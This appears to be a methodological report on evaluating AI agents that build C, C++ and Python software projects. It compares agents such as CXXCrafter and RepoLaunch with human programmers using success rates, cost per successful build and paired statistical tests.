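High scores also don't carry over to harder tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro built 84.9% of RepoLaunch's benchmark but solved only 47.1% of Wang and colleagues' research tasks. Those tasks gave the agent a nearly empty virtual machine, no Docker, and between 10 and 60 minutes to get the software ready to run an experiment from a research paper. All five models failed on the same 19 of the 51 tasks.

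### Reading a published comparison

Li, Lu and colleagues compare HerAgent with the agents previously tested on each benchmark, using the same model for both sides. This table shows their main results, with the number of attempts added.

| Benchmark and model | Earlier agent | HerAgent, three attempts | HerAgent's pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent-Bench, GPT-4o mini | ExecutionAgent: 66.0% (three attempts) | 70.0% | 60.7% |
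| Repo2Run-Bench, GPT-4o | Repo2Run: 86.0% (three attempts) | 87.1% | 70.6% |
| SetupBench, GPT-4.1 | OpenHands: 46.3% (attempts not stated) | 70.4% | 58.6% |
| Installamatic-Bench, GPT-4o mini | Installamatic: 52.0% (ten attempts) | 85.0% | 69.2% |

In the first two rows, both sides had three attempts, and HerAgent leads by only two projects out of 50 and five out of 420. Both leads are well within the variation between runs.

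HerAgent leads OpenHands by 24 points on SetupBench, but if OpenHands had only one attempt per project, the fair comparison is with HerAgent's pass@1, and the lead is 12 points. In its first run, HerAgent built 26 of the 54 projects, one more than OpenHands. Installamatic had the advantage of ten attempts and still built fewer projects than HerAgent did on an average single attempt, so that comparison is the most convincing of the four results.

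The step counts in the original table aren't comparable either. HerAgent averaged 51.6 steps on Repo2Run-Bench, and Repo2Run averaged 75.5. A step in Repo2Run is typically one command. HerAgent counts running a whole block of commands as one step, and its blocks for installing a project's dependencies contained 18 to 42 commands on average, depending on the benchmark. Repo2Run's average also covers only the 361 projects it built, whereas HerAgent's includes failures.

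The team says readers should keep the different numbers of attempts in mind, and it publishes the counts needed to calculate pass@1, which few papers on build agents do.

### Thirteen builds against eleven

RepoLaunch succeeded on 13 of 16 C and C++ builds (81%) and CXXCrafter on 11 (69%), but 16 builds are too few to show a clear difference. The 95% confidence intervals, about 57% to 93% for RepoLaunch and 44% to 86% for CXXCrafter, overlap heavily.

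The totals don't show which instances each agent built. The clearest possible win for RepoLaunch would be to have built all 11 of CXXCrafter's instances and two more. If the agents were equally good, each of those two extra instances would have been equally likely to go to either agent, and both would go to the same agent half the time.

Even these calculations are too generous because they treat the 16 instances as separate projects, when 15 of them are versions of five projects. Two of the five, Redis and Valkey, share most of their code because Valkey began as a copy of Redis. A problem with one project could make an agent fail three builds, which is more than the difference between the two agents.

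If the true success rates were 81% and 69%, each agent would have to attempt about 180 separate projects for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer would be enough if both agents attempted the same projects and the evaluator compared their results project by project.

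## Using human engineers as a baseline

Four experienced C and C++ programmers built 86 of the projects in Yu and colleagues' Top100 set, while CXXCrafter built 75. Other teams mostly used people to choose projects or prepare the correct answers, which does not produce a human success rate.

### Four programmers and 100 projects

All four programmers belonged to the research team. They began each project in a new Ubuntu 22.04 container, or on another system if the project required one. If a project supported several build systems, they used the one its documentation recommended. If the documentation recommended none, they picked one at random and changed to another if that one failed. Then they ran the default commands, which built 21 projects.

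The other 79 projects needed more than default commands. For these, the engineers fixed one error at a time, using their own knowledge and online resources. They recorded each error and checked that it was resolved. They successfully built 65 of the 79 (82%).

Five of the 14 failures hit the four-hour limit per project. Yu and colleagues thought this was enough time, since their server compiled even the Linux kernel in under 20 minutes. They call it a limit on build time, but they also say it left time for repeated attempts, so it probably covered the programmers' work as well as compiling.

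The other nine builds failed with errors that the programmers couldn't resolve. For example, the build of MuseScore, a program for writing sheet music, stopped because CMake didn't recognise a command in the project's build files. The team searched the projects' GitHub pages for the nine error messages and found that other developers had reported similar problems. Seven of the reports were still open, and the solutions in the two closed ones didn't help. The team concluded that these errors were unlikely to be fixed. But CXXCrafter built three of the 14 projects that the programmers couldn't, so a human failure doesn't mean a project was impossible to build.

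The programmers built all 30 image, video and web projects, but only seven of the ten database projects and seven of the ten audio projects. They didn't attempt the Awesome-CPP projects, so the comparison with people covers only Top100.

### When people can't fail

Hu and colleagues asked three developers to confirm that the projects chosen for CompileAgentBench could be compiled and to produce the reference files. The developers compiled all 100 projects, but the agent succeeds only if its files match theirs, so their 100% success rate is true by definition. The paper doesn't say whether the team dropped any candidates that the developers couldn't compile.

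The 12 graduate students who prepared Build-Bench failed to build some projects, and the benchmark excludes those. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of the 237 excluded projects the students failed to build and how many were unsuitable, for example because they were made for another operating system. The students' success rate could therefore be anywhere from 38% (148 of 385), if all 237 were human failures, to 100%, if none were. A count for each reason would narrow this range.

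The students also spent less than half an hour per project on average, including time to label the results. They may have given up on some projects that Yu and colleagues' programmers would have built.

In DeployBench, the benchmark of software from research papers, the researchers set up every candidate themselves and dropped those they couldn't reproduce. Their scripts pass the final check on all 51 tasks, while the best model solved 51%. This comparison isn't fair either, because only the researchers could discard tasks.

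In Wang and colleagues' study, three of the researchers who had built the reference versions also rated each task's difficulty, using factors such as the layers of dependencies and the debugging required. At least one of the five models solved 10 of the 12 easy tasks, 12 of the 20 medium ones and 10 of the 19 hard ones, so the ratings predicted the models' results fairly well. They also avoid the circularity of difficulty labels based on an agent's trial run.

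The same team can use people in both ways. Yu and colleagues also tested CXXCrafter on the 100 most-starred Java projects on GitHub. They removed 24 as unbuildable, and the agent built 57 of the remaining 76. If they had done the same with Top100 and kept only the 86 projects that their programmers built, the human success rate would have been 100%, and the results would have excluded CXXCrafter's three additional builds.

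### Which side had the advantage

Top100 is a real comparison because both sides could fail, but they worked under different conditions.

| Condition | Programmers | CXXCrafter | Probably favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Four hours per project | Ten rounds, no stated time limit | Agent |
| Experience with these projects | Gained during the work | Written into its prompts beforehand | Agent |
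| Project insiders | No maintainers took part | None | Agent |
| Attempts | Apparently one per project | One run per setting, several settings tried | Agent, slightly |
| Information | Online resources | Project files and the model's memory | Programmers |
| Build systems | Already installed | Installed by the agent | Programmers, slightly |
| Authorship | The programmers were authors of the study | The authors designed it | Unclear |

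The effect of the time limit is the easiest to bound. The programmers ran out of time on five projects, so with unlimited hours they could have built up to 91, assuming they had already done all they could on the other nine. Doubling CXXCrafter's limit to twenty rounds didn't help. Its failed builds took 2.67 hours on average, so some may well have run longer than a programmer was allowed.

CXXCrafter also started with lessons that the programmers had learned from the same 100 projects, though these probably gave it only a small advantage. The programmers could apply what they learned on one project, such as how to install SDL2, to the next, while CXXCrafter began each project with no memory of the others.

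None of the projects' own maintainers took part, so 86 is a result for skilled outsiders. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares how long maintainers and outside contractors took on issues from one of METR's own code repositories. On the four issues with times for both groups, the maintainers were about 5 to 18 times as fast. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The test was tiny and involved changing code rather than building it, but someone who works on a database every day presumably has a similar advantage in building it. For a security analyst who needs somebody else's program, outsiders are the more useful comparison because the maintainers are rarely available.

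The effect of single attempts is harder to judge because Yu and colleagues don't say whether the four programmers divided up the projects or worked on them together. If they divided them, another programmer might have succeeded on some of the 14 failures. If they worked together, each human attempt drew on four people's knowledge. The main result for the agent is the best of three runs with different round limits, which gives the agent a small advantage.

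The programmers also wrote the paper, which could have biased the comparison in either direction. Researchers who study build errors would probably persist longer than hired contractors. But these researchers also had an interest in their agent's success, and they judged the builds themselves. Yu and colleagues cite their long experience with C and C++ as a reason to trust the study. That experience supports their diagnosis of errors, but independent engineers and judges would have made the comparison more convincing.

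On balance, these conditions probably helped the agent more than the people, so the programmers' lead of 11 projects is more likely to understate than overstate skilled engineers' advantage over this 2024 agent. The same lead may not hold against agents from 2026. A team testing a newer agent against the same 86 would also need to recover the exact versions the programmers built, since the study didn't pin them.

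### Measured times, estimates and action counts

Many benchmarks describe human performance by how long a task takes, but these times are only as reliable as their source. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) sorts benchmarks into three groups by how well their human times are documented. In the first group, people attempted every task. In the second, people attempted a random sample of the tasks, or the times are approximate. In the third, the times are only estimates.

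One benchmark can mix recorded and estimated human times. METR (2026) uses about 230 tasks, some timed from people's recorded attempts and others estimated, to calculate a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In the 2025 paper, the researchers based their estimates on informal test runs and on similar tasks that people had completed. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses an LLM to estimate how long a typical AI researcher would need. Such an estimate may help rank tasks by length, but nobody has shown that a person can do the work in that time.

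Measured times are also biased if they include only successful attempts. Suppose four engineers try to build a project within four hours. One finishes in 30 minutes, another takes two hours, and the other two run out of time. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the successful times, √(30 × 120), which gives 60 minutes, even though three of the four engineers needed two hours or more. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives this as one reason to distrust METR's times.

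*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* acknowledges the bias and suggests that it is worst for long tasks, where people often succeeded less than half the time. Survival analysis, a statistical method for incomplete observations, can partly correct the bias by treating a failed four-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than four hours. METR (2026) expects this to lengthen its task times, and expects that different conventions for human times could change its time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

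METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If a project needs only `make`, a human time of ten minutes might consist almost entirely of this overhead.

Some researchers count actions instead. Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *SetupBench*, tested OpenHands on 93 set-up tasks, such as installing packages and configuring databases. They report that 38% to 89% of its actions were unnecessary "compared to optimal human behavior", which means it took 1.6 to 9 times as many actions as it needed. *OSWorld-Human* contains a similar comparison for agents that operate desktop programs. People determined a sequence of steps for each task, and even the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary.

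These figures show how much effort an agent wastes, but they don't show that it wastes more than a person would. An optimal sequence leaves out the dead ends that real engineers also run into. Yu and colleagues' programmers, for example, tried several compiler versions on one project and still failed to build it. To compare the efficiency of people and agents, researchers would have to record every command the people ran, including the useless ones.

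### Designing a fairer comparison

Whom to recruit depends on whose work the agent might do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That suits a test of general human abilities, but most adults have never compiled a program. For builds, engineers from outside the research team who regularly use C and C++ would be a better choice. Ten or more would be preferable to four, because if four people divide the projects equally, one person's weaknesses affect a quarter of the results.

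Each engineer should state in advance which projects they have built before. The evaluator can then give those projects to someone else, or report them separately. Maintainers would make a useful second group. If a maintainer can supply a working recipe for a project that the outsiders couldn't build, the project was buildable and the failure can be attributed to the outsiders. Assigning projects at random would keep one person from getting all the databases, and randomizing their order would spread the benefits of practice evenly across projects.

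Engineers and agents should start from the same pinned commit, in the same container, on equally fast machines. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also calls for the same instructions, answer format and tools. Identical conditions can still favor one side. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) uses Firestone's distinction between performance (how someone does on a test) and competence (what they are able to do). An engineer who normally works in a graphical editor may do badly in a bare terminal, where an agent works well. A short practice build before the measured ones would reduce this problem. Both sides should submit a script, and the evaluator should replay and check each one without knowing who wrote it.

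Evaluators also need to decide whether people may use AI. METR discarded attempts at its main set of longer tasks in which people used forbidden AI tools, but it allowed AI tools on RE-Bench, a set of research problems, which may have raised the human scores. Yu and colleagues mention only "online resources", which could include a chatbot. An evaluator who can afford it should test engineers both with and without AI, because the results without AI show what people can do by themselves and the results with it are closer to how many engineers now work. Screen recordings, which METR used to prevent cheating, would help enforce a ban.

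A time limit can apply to both people and agents, but a limit on repair rounds has no clear human equivalent. The evaluator could allow each side eight hours and record whether the build was finished after one, two, four and eight hours. Readers could then compare success rates at each point. Recording people's working time separately from their time waiting for the compiler would also help.

Pay can distort the results. METR gave its contractors bonuses for completing a task and for being faster than others, so they could earn more by guessing quickly or abandoning a hard task for an easier one. The researchers calculated a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours for the contractors, who could be paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low.

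*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using the contractors' failure rates anyway, because people also become less reliable as tasks get longer. Holding agents to a fixed success rate may therefore demand more of them than of people. The argument also applies to builds. CXXCrafter built at least 68% of the 79 projects that default commands couldn't build, which looks poor against an assumed human rate of 100% but much better against the programmers' 82%. Still, a human failure rate is informative only if people had a reason to keep trying. Hourly pay with a bonus for each verified build would give them one, but it would also remove the reward for speed, so an evaluator who mainly wants to measure time may prefer METR's scheme.

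At least two engineers should independently attempt each project, or each project in a random subset if money is short. Each attempt at a project needs a different engineer, because someone who has built it once will remember how. The evaluator can then calculate pass@1 and pass@k for people with the same formula as for agents. Yu and colleagues' four programmers failed to build 14 projects, but without repeated attempts, we can't tell whether most other engineers would also fail.

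The published data should include every failed attempt and the reason for it, for example that the engineer ran out of time, gave up, had faulty equipment, or thought a build had worked when it failed the check. For their 2025 paper, METR's researchers kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. The discarded attempts include rule violations and work on tasks outside the study as well as ordinary failures, so readers can't calculate a success rate from those totals alone.

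*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, has a short checklist that would work as well for software builds. It requires the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, the conditions of the human test, and any important differences from the AI test. A report without a human baseline should explain why. Yu and colleagues give the number of programmers, their connection to the team, and the time limit. They describe the programmers' experience only as "extensive" and don't say who worked on which project or whether anyone used AI.

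## Counting time and money

Yu and colleagues report 875 seconds and $0.41 per successful build for CXXCrafter. The cost includes failed builds, but the time does not. Including failures, the agent used an average of about 68 minutes of machine time per success.

### What there is to count

Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Papers on build agents usually report this cost and leave out most others. *ACEM* (2026), a cost-estimation model for software projects that agents carry out, has a separate term for the people who stay involved. The table lists what an evaluator could count.

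| Cost | What it covers | What the teams report |
|---|---|---|
| Model tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Yu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues give tokens and dollars, Wang and colleagues tokens, Hu and colleagues and Li, Lu and colleagues dollars |
| Computing | Processors and memory | Several describe their machines, but none gives a price |
| Storage | Containers, downloads and build files | Only Yu and colleagues give a total |
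| Elapsed time | From the start of a run to its end | All except Li and colleagues, who say only that their experiments took 30 days |
| Human attention | Starting runs, clearing disks, taking over failures | No figures for agent runs |
| Checking | Confirming that accepted builds work | No separate figures |
| Development | Designing the agent and its prompts | Li and colleagues say five people refined RepoLaunch over a year |

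Developing an agent can easily cost more than everything else, though someone who downloads the finished agent pays none of that cost. If the year of work on RepoLaunch took 1,800 hours at $50 an hour, it cost $90,000. Spread over the roughly 3,600 builds the team attempted while creating its bug-fixing tasks, that is $25 per build, more than ten times the average model fee.

### CXXCrafter's bill

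Yu and colleagues publish enough detail to separate successes from failures on the Top100 projects.

| | 75 successes | 25 failures | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 1.88 million | 2.42 million | 4.30 million |
| Output tokens | 0.40 million | 0.23 million | 0.62 million |
| Token cost | $15.37 | $15.48 | $30.85 |
| Token cost per project | $0.20 | $0.62 | $0.31 |
| Machine time | 18 hours | 67 hours | 85 hours |
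| Machine time per project | 15 minutes | 160 minutes | 51 minutes |

The failures used half the money and nearly four fifths of the time. To include them, add each success's share of the failures to its own cost:

cost per success = *c<sub>s</sub>* + *c<sub>f</sub>* × (failures / successes)

Here *c<sub>s</sub>* is the average cost or time of a successful run, and *c<sub>f</sub>* is the average for a failed run. CXXCrafter had one failure for every three successes, so the token cost per success is $0.20 + $0.62/3 = $0.41, and the time is 15 + 160/3 = 68 minutes.

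A one-hour limit per build would have kept the time spent on failures to at most 25 hours and cut the time per success to 35 minutes or less. This assumes that no successful build needed more than an hour, which can't be checked from the published averages.

The machines probably cost about as much as the tokens. *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026), a physics paper whose calculation relied on LLM agents, gives cloud prices of about $0.014 to $0.045 per processor core per hour. If each CXXCrafter build used ten cores, the number Zhang and colleagues assigned to each of their own builds, the 85 hours would have cost between $12 and $38. RepoLaunch's six machines had 336 cores in total, and 30 days of their time would cost $3,400 to $10,900 at these prices. The model fees for the 3,320 Linux builds in its main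 experiment come to roughly $6,200.

Storage caused more trouble than time or money. The CXXCrafter experiment produced over 50 TB of container images and saved build steps, but the team's three servers had less than 10 TB of disk space combined. Someone must have emptied the disks repeatedly, and deleting saved steps makes later builds slower. The 50 TB probably covers more than the 100 runs in the table, since otherwise each project would have averaged over 500 GB.

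### Failures in newer agents

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 on their research software tasks. All five models used more tokens on tasks they failed than on tasks they solved. The last column below shows the total tokens each model used, including on failed tasks, divided by the number of tasks it solved.

| Model | Tokens per solved task | Tokens per failed task | Minutes, solved / failed | All tokens per success |
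|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.63 million | 2.69 million | 14.6 / 21.8 | 4.2 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.84 million | 2.36 million | 15.8 / 21.1 | 4.5 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.49 million | 2.94 million | 10.1 / 18.1 | 9.3 million |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.42 million | 0.80 million | 11.5 / 14.3 | 6.4 million |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.45 million | 0.66 million | 10.2 / 5.8 | 8.3 million |

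GPT-5.4-Mini needed twice as many tokens per solved task as GPT-5.3-Codex, although it looks the most economical when failures are ignored. It used less than a third as many tokens per attempted task, but it failed nearly 12 tasks for each one it solved. It could still cost less in dollars, because providers charge less per token for small models.

Some of the gap between solved and failed tasks exists because hard tasks take longer whether or not the agent succeeds. The time limits of 10 to 60 minutes also kept failures from becoming as expensive as CXXCrafter's. GPT-5.4-Mini spent less time on failures than on successes because it usually gave up early.

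### What a build costs in 2026

RepoLaunch, running GPT-5, cost about $0.65 per Python project and $2.68 per C or C++ project. The C and C++ figure includes $0.79 for a final stage that writes commands for rebuilding the project and reading its test results. The older version used for the Python projects didn't have this stage. Without it, a C or C++ project cost $1.90, still about three times as much as a Python project. The agent built 82% of the C and C++ projects, so each successful build cost about $2.30, excluding the final stage.

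That is more than five times what CXXCrafter cost per success in 2024, even though tokens have become cheaper. RepoLaunch's preparation and build stages use 2.7 million input tokens per C or C++ project, compared with CXXCrafter's 43,000. RepoLaunch also has to run the project's tests, and it works one command at a time, sending the whole conversation to the model again at every step. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, a 30-step conversation is only 150,000 tokens long, but the model processes 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30), or about 2.3 million.

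HerAgent's average model fee per project ranged from $0.02 with GPT-4o mini to $0.45 with GPT-5.4, both on Installamatic-Bench. With GPT-5.4, the four benchmarks cost between $0.18 and $0.45 per project and took 14 to 21 minutes. Li, Lu and colleagues ran every project three times, and it isn't clear whether these amounts cover one attempt or all three. On SetupBench, the fee was $0.30 and three attempts built 90.7% of the projects, so the cost per project built is $0.33 if the fee covers all three attempts and $0.99 if it covers one.

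A user would normally stop at the first success. Given how often attempts at each SetupBench project succeeded, the user would make an average of 1.4 attempts per project instead of three. Even if $0.30 is the price of a single attempt, each project built would then cost about $0.46.

### When the cheapest success is a poor choice

An agent can have a low cost per success because it succeeds only on easy projects. Li, Lu and colleagues tested a version of HerAgent that rewrites a failed block of commands from scratch instead of repairing it. This version cost $0.12 per project and built 74.1% of the projects in SetupBench, or $0.16 per success. The full agent cost $0.31 per project and built 90.7%, or $0.34 per success. But each additional project that the full agent built cost about $1.13, less than the cost of a minute and a half of an engineer's time at $50 an hour.

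In Hu and colleagues' tests of CompileAgent, DeepSeek-v2.5 built 91 of 100 projects for $3.31, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet built 96 for $22.02. The five additional builds cost about $3.74 each, roughly a hundred times DeepSeek's average cost per success. That price is still worth paying for anyone who would otherwise build those five by hand. Claude also finished the whole set in 5.4 hours, compared with 11.4 for DeepSeek.

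Methods without model fees aren't necessarily cheap either. The script OSS-Fuzz-Gen took 53 hours on the same 100 projects and built 25. At ten cores and the higher cloud price, those hours would cost about $24, the same as CompileAgent's model fees and machine time with Claude combined. The paper doesn't explain why the script was so slow. Scripts can be faster. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GHCC averaged 48 seconds per project and stopped at its first failure on each one. But it built so few projects that it took about 8 minutes per strict success, close to the 10 minutes of OSS-Build-Agent with GPT-4o. The two ran on different hardware, so the comparison is rough.

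### Hours of human work

Three of the teams recorded how long people spent on their projects.

| Team | Hours | Projects attempted | Hours per attempt | Projects built | Hours per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 153 | 79 | 1.9 | 65 | 2.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | 46 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 150 | 385 | 0.4 | 148 | 1.0 |

The hours per attempt differ by a factor of five, mostly because the teams did different work. The first team's hours exclude projects that default commands could build. The second team chose projects with clear instructions. The third team's students could reject some projects almost at once, but they also had to label the rest.

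Using the wrong figure can therefore greatly change a comparison. At $50 an hour, a human attempt costs about $97 by the first team's average and $19 by the third's, or 236 and 47 times CXXCrafter's $0.41. Neither ratio is right for Top100, because the $0.41 covers all 100 projects, including 21 that default commands could build, while the $97 excludes those 21 and the $19 comes from other projects.

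None of the three teams separates active work from waiting for the compiler. If a programmer did other work during long builds, 153 hours could overstate the labor involved.

### People and the agent on the same projects

A fairer comparison uses the same 100 projects for both sides. It requires an assumed wage but not each programmer's salary, and the comparison below uses $50 an hour.

At that wage, the programmers' 153 hours cost $7,650, or $89 for each of the 86 projects they built. This excludes the time they spent on the 21 easy projects, which was unrecorded but probably short. The table adds one item at a time to the agent's side of the comparison.

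| Included in the agent's cost | Cost per success | Human cost divided by agent cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for successful runs only | $0.20 | 434 |
| Tokens for all runs | $0.41 | 216 |
| Plus ten cores at $0.045 each per hour | $0.92 | 97 |
| Plus five minutes of a person's time per project | $6.48 | 14 |
| Plus an engineer who waits for every run to finish | $63 | 1.4 |

The five minutes are an assumed allowance for starting the run and checking the result. They add far more to the cost than the tokens do, so a faster way to check this agent's builds could save more money than a cheaper model. They also make the ratio less sensitive to the wage. As the wage rises from $25 to $100 an hour, the ratio for tokens alone rises from 108 to 433, while the ratio that includes machines and checking rises only from 12 to 15.

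The last row is an extreme case, because most people would start the runs in the evening and read the results the next day. But waiting matters to someone who needs a particular program now. CXXCrafter's successful runs took 15 minutes on average, but a quarter of its runs failed, and those delayed the start of a manual build by more than two and a half hours.

The ratios also leave out the cost of dealing with the agent's failures. If programmers took over the 25 projects the agent failed to build and spent their usual 1.9 hours on each, the total cost would be about $2,900, or 62% less than the $7,650 for doing everything by hand. These projects are probably harder than average, and at four hours each the saving would shrink to 28%. These percentages are a better guide than a ratio of 216 for a user who needs every project attempted until someone builds it or gives up.

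### Why published costs rarely compare

Repo2Run, the agent for Python projects, has two published costs per project. Li, Lu and colleagues list $3.56 for GPT-4o on Repo2Run's own benchmark. Li and colleagues measured $0.70 in a later experiment on other projects, probably with GPT-5. Such differences are common and have several causes.

A model's price can change while its name stays the same. Yu and colleagues paid $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens to run CXXCrafter with GPT-4o in September 2024. Zhang and colleagues' token counts and costs for GPT-4o are consistent with prices of $2.50 and $10. At those prices, the same CXXCrafter run would have cost $17 instead of $31, or $0.23 per success.

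Caching can have an even larger effect. Providers give a discount on text that the model has recently processed, which in a long agent run is most of the input. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) expresses the cost of a model call in units of one uncached input token:

cost = (*x* − *x<sub>cache</sub>*) + *r<sub>c</sub>x<sub>cache</sub>* + *r<sub>o</sub>y*

Here *x* is the number of input tokens, *x<sub>cache</sub>* the number of those cached, and *y* the number of output tokens. The relative price of cached input is *r<sub>c</sub>*, and that of output is *r<sub>o</sub>*. In that paper, *r<sub>c</sub>* is 1/5 for the GLM model and 7/220 for DeepSeek. For a run with a million input tokens, 90% of them cached, and 10,000 output tokens, caching cuts the bill by about 70% with GLM and 85% with DeepSeek. Readers can't work out either bill from a paper that gives only total input tokens.

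Parallel work makes reported times ambiguous. In *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026), agents wrote a compiler in 123 hours of elapsed time, but their overlapping runs total 666 hours. ExecutionAgent's published time of 74 minutes per project comes from runs that processed five projects at once. HerAgent appears three times as fast, at 23 minutes on the same benchmark, but some of that difference may come from ExecutionAgent's projects sharing a machine.

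Teams also differ in which runs they count. Repo2Run's published figure of 29 minutes per project covers only successful runs, as does its step count, while HerAgent's figure of 24 minutes includes failures. Stopping rules affect the average too, since an agent that gives up after one error spends little time or money on projects it can't build.

Some tables combine costs measured on different projects. Zhang and colleagues list $0.34 per project for OSS-Build-Agent and $0.16 for CompileAgent. They took the $0.16 from CompileAgent's own paper, where the agent worked on popular, well-documented projects, so it might have cost more on Build-Bench. They also warn that the two agents' times were measured on different hardware.

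### Figures to publish

Most of these problems would disappear if teams published a short record of every attempt, including the failures:

- the project's exact version, the verdict and the reason the run stopped
- the model's exact version, with uncached input, cached input and output tokens listed separately
- the fee, the date of the price list, and whether the team paid that price or used a subscription
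- the start and end times, the processor cores and memory available, and how many other runs shared the machine
- the peak disk space
- the minutes people spent on starting, repairing and checking the run

Development hours need reporting only once. The summary should give separate totals for successes and failures, as Yu and colleagues do for tokens, so that readers can calculate the cost per success and update it when prices change. Teams whose agents call other agents should check for double counting. In *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution*, each parent agent's record already includes the tokens of the agents it started, so adding up all the records would count those tokens more than once.

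## Comparing which projects people and agents can build

CXXCrafter built 75 of the Top100 projects and the four programmers built 86, but these totals don't show whether the agent built anything that people couldn't. To find out, an evaluator has to compare the success sets, the projects each side built. Yu and colleagues report enough data to fill in a two-by-two table.

| | People succeeded | People failed | Total |
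|---|---|---|---|
| CXXCrafter succeeded | 72 | 3 | 75 |
| CXXCrafter failed | 14 | 11 | 25 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

Very different tables could produce the same totals. At one extreme, all 75 projects the agent built would be among the 86 that people built, and adding the agent to a team of programmers would yield no extra builds. At the other extreme, the agent would have built all 14 projects that people failed on but only 61 of those they built, and together they would have built all 100.

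The actual table is much closer to the first extreme, with people and the agent mostly struggling with the same software. If the agent's success were unrelated to people's, it should have built about three quarters of the 14 projects that people failed on, which is 10 or 11, but it built three. The correlation between the two sides' results is 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical results.

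Yu and colleagues name the 14 projects that people failed to build, so we can work out the 11 that neither people nor agents built. These are the databases FoundationDB, ArangoDB and ScyllaDB, the audio projects openFrameworks, MuseScore and wav2letter, and also Codon, RT-Thread, Cocos2d-x, LocalAI and Qv2ray.

### Testing the 11-point gap

McNemar's test is the usual way to compare two methods that attempted the same projects. It uses only the discordant projects, which one side built and the other did not, because the rest don't favor either side. In Top100, 17 of the 100 projects are discordant. People built 14 of these, and agents built the other 3.

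If people and the agent were equally good, each discordant project would be equally likely to go to either side, like a coin toss. The chance that the agent would get three or fewer of the 17 is:

(1 + 17 + 136 + 680) / 2<sup>17</sup> = 834 / 131,072 = 0.0064

The numbers in brackets count the ways the agent could get zero, one, two or three projects. Doubling the result, to allow for an equally lopsided split in the agent's favor, gives a p-value of 0.013. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) lists a variant called mid-p among the standard improvements for small counts. Mid-p includes only half the probability of the observed split, and gives 0.0075.

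The p-value doesn't show how large the gap is. For that, we need the standard error of the difference:

√(17 − 11²/100) / 100 = 0.040

The 95% interval for the programmers' lead is 11 points plus or minus 1.96 × 4.0, or about 3 to 19 points, so the lead could plausibly be small or quite large.

Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of projects would give a wider interval, from about 0 to 22 points. By the formula in Kotawala's paper, an evaluator would need about 103 projects for an 80% chance of detecting a gap like this one, so Top100 was just about large enough. If people and the agent attempted different projects, the evaluator would need 200. Kotawala found a similar reduction on a public leaderboard, where paired comparisons of language models typically needed less than half as many questions as unpaired ones.

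Many papers publish only totals, so readers can't run McNemar's test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb for such cases, which is that the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one model's score, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Top100 this gives 3.5 points using the people's score and 4.3 using the agent's, compared with the true 4.0. Wang found the pattern in comparisons between language models, and one close match doesn't prove that it also holds when comparing agents with people.

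### What could change the result

The test treats the projects as a random sample from a larger population. As Kotawala points out, without that assumption the gap on these particular projects is a fixed quantity and there is nothing to test. Top100 is a selection of popular projects, not a random sample. For these 100 projects alone, we already know that people built 11 more. For C and C++ software in general, the interval of 3 to 19 points understates the uncertainty.

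The calculation also treats each project as separate evidence. If the agent failed on several projects because it couldn't install the same graphics library, those failures amount to one problem. Kotawala shows how much this can matter with MMLU-Pro, a language model exam covering 14 subjects. Four of nine gaps between neighboring models in the ranking were too small for the exam to resolve reliably. The number rose to six once Kotawala allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject.

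Errors in judging the builds also matter, because so few projects decide the result. If three of the agent's 14 losses were working builds that the judge wrongly rejected, the split would be 11 to 3 and the p-value 0.057, just above the conventional limit of 0.05.

The test also can't explain the result for any single project, because it gives the same p-value whichever three projects the agent built. For that, we have to look at the three cases individually.

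### The three projects that only the agent built

Cquery helps code editors find definitions and errors in C++ code. Its build stopped with a message about `std::unique_lock` that suggested a missing header. The programmers suspected the Clang compiler and tried several versions, including 7 and 11, without success. They later found that cquery's build script defaults to Clang 7 for Ubuntu 14.04, which doesn't work on Ubuntu 22.04. CXXCrafter suggested Ubuntu 20.04, where Clang 7 works.

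When building Paddle, a machine-learning framework, the linker reported an undefined reference in `libdnnl.so`, part of the oneDNN library. The programmers confirmed that oneDNN was installed and tested various versions of it. CXXCrafter found that the version of another library, protobuf, didn't match. Paddle's `requirements.txt` file asks for protobuf 3.20.2 or later, and the programmers had overlooked this requirement.

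DOOM, the 1990s video game, also failed to build at the linking stage, because its old code declares `errno`, a variable that holds error numbers, in a way that no longer matches the system's library. The error looked like a problem with 32-bit libraries or with the container, so the programmers adjusted those. CXXCrafter changed the source code, and the game then built.

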